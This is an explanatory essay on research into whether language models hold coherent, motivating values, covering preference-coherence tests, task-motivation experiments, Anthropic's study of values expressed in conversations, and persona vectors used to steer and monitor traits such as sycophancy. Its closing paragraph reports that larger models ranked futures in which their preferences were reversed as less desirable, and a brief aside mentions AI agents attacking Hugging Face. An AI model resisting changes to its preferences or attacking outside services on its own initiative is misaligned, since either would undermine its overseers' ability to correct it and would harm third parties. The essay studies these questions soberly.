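A set of scores can fit a model's past choices without predicting how it will choose when the options change. In *Incoherent Values?*, Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) therefore changed the options in small steps. If a model would rather give a town a clinic that opens one day a week than a new library, it should also prefer a clinic that opens every day to the library, since that is a better version of the same thing.

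Ajayi and colleagues took 100 of Mazeika and colleagues' outcomes and wrote three weaker and three stronger versions of each. They had models compare all seven versions with thirty unrelated outcomes, twenty times each. A coherent model should never choose a stronger version over an unrelated outcome less often than it chooses a weaker one. When the models compared the versions with each other directly, they picked the stronger one about 97 percent of the time. But when they compared all seven versions with an unrelated outcome, their choices met the coherence standard in only 59.5 percent of cases, on average. So a model might choose a daily clinic over a weekly one, but still choose the weekly clinic over a library more often than it chooses the daily clinic over the library.

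This test is strict, because even a drop from 50 to 48 percent counts as a failure. The models' choices mostly moved in the right direction, and people would probably fail sometimes too. But the results count against the claim that coherence grows with size. When the models answered without reasoning first, the smallest version of GPT-5.4 passed 25.3 percent of the time, the middle one 54.1 percent and the largest 41.3 percent. With reasoning, these figures rose to 58.2, 74.3 and 58.6 percent.

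The models were also more coherent about some subjects than others. With reasoning, they passed 89 percent of the time on questions about life and species, but only 43 percent on religion and 39 percent on personal freedom. Ajayi and colleagues suggest that the models may be reproducing disagreements in the text they learned from. If so, it may be a mistake to ask whether a model has coherent values in general. It may have them on some subjects and not others, much as a person can have firm views about cruelty to animals and hardly any about zoning laws.

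Economists have reached similarly cautious conclusions. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) found that the models it tested made different economic trade-offs depending on how the researchers presented the options. It concludes that a model can reason well and still have no stable preference. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) recommends using such tests to diagnose a trained system, but not to infer that it has a stable utility function.

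### Do the preferences move models to act?

Even a coherent ranking would satisfy only half of Pitt's definition, because a value also has to motivate. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, tested the other half. They used Mazeika and colleagues' method to score the preferences of seven models, and the scores correctly predicted 94.4 percent of new choices. Then they asked the models to write essays, summaries of grant proposals, reports on technical failures, and translations. Each prompt said that the task was a competition and that a sponsor would fund a certain outcome if the model's entry won. The model ranked some of these outcomes high and others low. Three AI judges compared the entries without knowing which outcome each was written for.

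The models did not produce better work when it served outcomes they preferred. Their entries for those outcomes won 51.2 percent of the comparisons, about what chance would produce, and none of the 28 combinations of model and task showed a reliable improvement. Urging the models to try hard improved their work in 25 of the 28 combinations, so they could have done better.

This is good evidence that a ranking on a questionnaire needn't motivate a model, but it doesn't show that the model has no preferences. A surgeon may like one patient more than another and still operate on both with equal care. The models may also have treated the sponsor as obviously fictional.

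However, the models wrote worse entries when the sponsor's cause was harmful. These entries won only 40.5 percent of comparisons against entries written with no sponsor, after Zhou and Ackerman had left out answers in which the models openly refused. They had picked causes that developers had probably trained the models to avoid, so the result suggests that some trained aversions affect a model's work even when nobody asks about them. They also describe research by Slama and colleagues, who found that models' preferences matched the advice they gave about donations and the requests they refused, but had little or no consistent effect on how well the models performed tasks.

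*AI Revealed Preferences* (2026) instead has models carry out the tasks they choose, so a model that picks essay writing over data entry has to write the essay. Twenty models from ten companies had similar preferences about which questions to answer and which kinds of work to do. Because these choices have consequences, they are better evidence than choices between imaginary outcomes. But they may not require the model to sacrifice anything, and a choice shows commitment most clearly when it involves a sacrifice.

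### Values in real conversations

People mostly use language models for practical help, and rarely ask them to choose between unrelated outcomes. In *Values in the Wild* (2025), researchers at Anthropic looked for values in what Claude told its users. They sampled about 700,000 anonymized conversations from one week in February 2025 and kept the roughly 308,000 in which Claude had to do more than state facts. They had a language model list the values each response expressed, and grouped the results into 3,307 distinct values. Helpfulness and professionalism were among the most common. Other values depended on the subject, so Claude often stressed healthy boundaries when people asked for relationship advice, and accuracy when they asked about disputed historical events.

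Claude strongly supported the values users expressed in about 28 percent of these conversations. It reframed them in 6.6 percent and strongly resisted them in 3 percent, mostly when users wanted something harmful or unethical. The resistance is more informative than the agreement, because a model that only echoed its users would agree just as often but wouldn't resist.

The study covers far more ordinary behavior than the forced choices, but it measures the values Claude expressed, and a salesman can express concern for his customers all day without feeling any. The study also used Claude to identify those values, and a model trained to be helpful may over-identify helpfulness. Since Anthropic trained Claude to be helpful and avoid harm, the results could simply mean that the training mostly worked.

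### Pitt's question about location

Pitt asked his opponents to point to the value in a drawing of an overpass. Several research groups have now looked for something like a value inside a language model. Mazeika and colleagues recorded a model's internal activity as it read about an outcome, and used a simple formula to predict from that activity how highly the model would rank the outcome. In the larger models, these predictions came close to the scores calculated from the models' choices. But this doesn't prove that a model uses the information when it chooses, because internal activity can correlate with choices without causing them.

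In *Persona Vectors* (2025), Runjin Chen and colleagues, in work connected with Anthropic, went further by changing a model's internal activity. They studied three traits, which they called evil, sycophancy and a tendency to make things up. They told a model to show each trait in some answers and avoid it in others, then averaged its activity over each group of answers. The persona vector is the difference between the two averages. If a model's activity consisted of only two numbers, which averaged 5 and 2 when it flattered people and 1 and 2 when it didn't, the vector for flattery would be 4 and 0. Adding this vector to the model's activity should make it flatter people more, and subtracting it should have the opposite effect.

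Chen and colleagues found roughly this in two small open-weight models. They could also use the vectors to monitor for unwanted character changes during training. Their work, like OpenAI's on the patterns behind emergent misalignment, gives Pitt something observable to examine.

But locating a trait in a model doesn't show that the trait is a value. Researchers could presumably find a vector for writing in French or talking like a pirate the same way. As with OpenAI's patterns, it is still people who judge a trait to be bad.

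Pitt's question is also unfair to AI systems if he wouldn't ask it about people. A surgeon examining a person's brain wouldn't find a value with a color or a weight, and nobody can yet adjust a person's honesty by adding numbers to her brain activity. We attribute values to people mainly because of what they say and do. If that evidence is enough for people, Pitt can't reject AI values only because nobody can see them in the machine.

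### Four readings of the evidence

Researchers who accept the same results still disagree about what they mean. The main readings make different predictions:

| Reading | What it claims | What it predicts |
|---|---|---|
| Real dispositions | The model has lasting tendencies to favor some outcomes. | Its choices survive changes of wording and setting, and affect what it does when nobody is asking about preferences. |
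| Role-play | The model plays whatever character the text calls for. | Its choices are consistent within one character and change when the character does. |
| Artifact of the test | The question creates the preference. | The preference disappears with a different format, and nothing outside the test depends on it. |
| Makers' values at one remove | The model repeats the values of the people who wrote its training text and trained it. | Models with similar training agree, and retraining changes their preferences. |

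The idea that the tests create the preferences explains very well why GPT-4o switched to "No preference" and why preferred outcomes didn't improve any model's essays. It doesn't explain why models refuse some requests or write worse for harmful causes, and it has trouble explaining the rankings that stayed the same in seven languages.

The role-play reading goes back to Murray Shanahan and colleagues, who suggested in 2023 that a language model has no single character and can produce a great many. Mazeika and colleagues' own work includes a check that supports this, in which they told a model to answer as various American politicians and compared the resulting scores. The scores for Bernie Sanders and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez correlated at 0.98, where 1 would be perfect agreement, while those for Sanders and Donald Trump correlated at only 0.13. The same model can evidently produce very different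 rankings on request, so a consistent set of answers doesn't show that the model itself holds those values. *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (2026) similarly argues that a model's preferences change with the setting in which people use it.

Still, models have a default character, which most users meet. Ajayi and colleagues cite a growing body of work in which such characters correspond to stable patterns inside the model and so are more than a superficial act. If an actor played the same kindhearted man in every conversation for twenty years, his friends would have little reason to call it a role. They would have more reason if a stranger could make him cruel by handing him a new script, and users can sometimes do nearly that to a language model.

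The case for real dispositions is therefore strongest for values that survive such attempts. In current models, some refusals to cause harm probably come closest to meeting this standard, while rankings of countries are much further from it. Even a firm refusal is only a disposition, and whether having one is enough to count as endorsing a value depends on whether function is all that matters.

Pitt would probably choose the last reading, and there are good reasons for it. Models from competing companies have similar preferences, which Mazeika and colleagues attribute to overlapping training text. Training also makes a large difference. In Ajayi and colleagues' test, a version of GLM-4.5 that had learned only to predict text passed 10.1 percent of the time, while the finished assistant, without reasoning, passed 79.5 percent of the time. The researchers had to test the two versions differently,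 so the true gap may be smaller. Mazeika and colleagues also retrained a small model to share the preferences of a simulated citizens' assembly, which raised its agreement with the assembly from 73.2 to 90.6 percent.

But this works only if "the makers' values" is defined very broadly. No developer wanted GPT-4o to rank lives by nationality, and nobody at OpenAI told its agents to attack Hugging Face. If the makers include everyone who wrote some of the training text, they disagree about nearly everything, and it isn't clear whose values the model reflects.

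Showing that a value came from someone else also doesn't show that it still belongs to them. If a girl learns honesty from her parents, the honesty is still hers. Pitt could answer that she can later think about what her parents taught her and reject it, while a developer can replace a model's preferences at any time. That difference is real, but it is one of degree, since people can also lose their values through indoctrination or brain injury.

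Mazeika and colleagues looked for signs that models prefer to keep their current preferences. They described futures in which a model's preference between two outcomes had reversed, then asked the model to rank those futures. Larger models were more averse to losing their stronger preferences. Mazeika and colleagues say this doesn't show that present models resist such changes. Zhou and Ackerman's results are a good reason for the same caution, because a model can rank an outcome very low and do nothing to prevent it.
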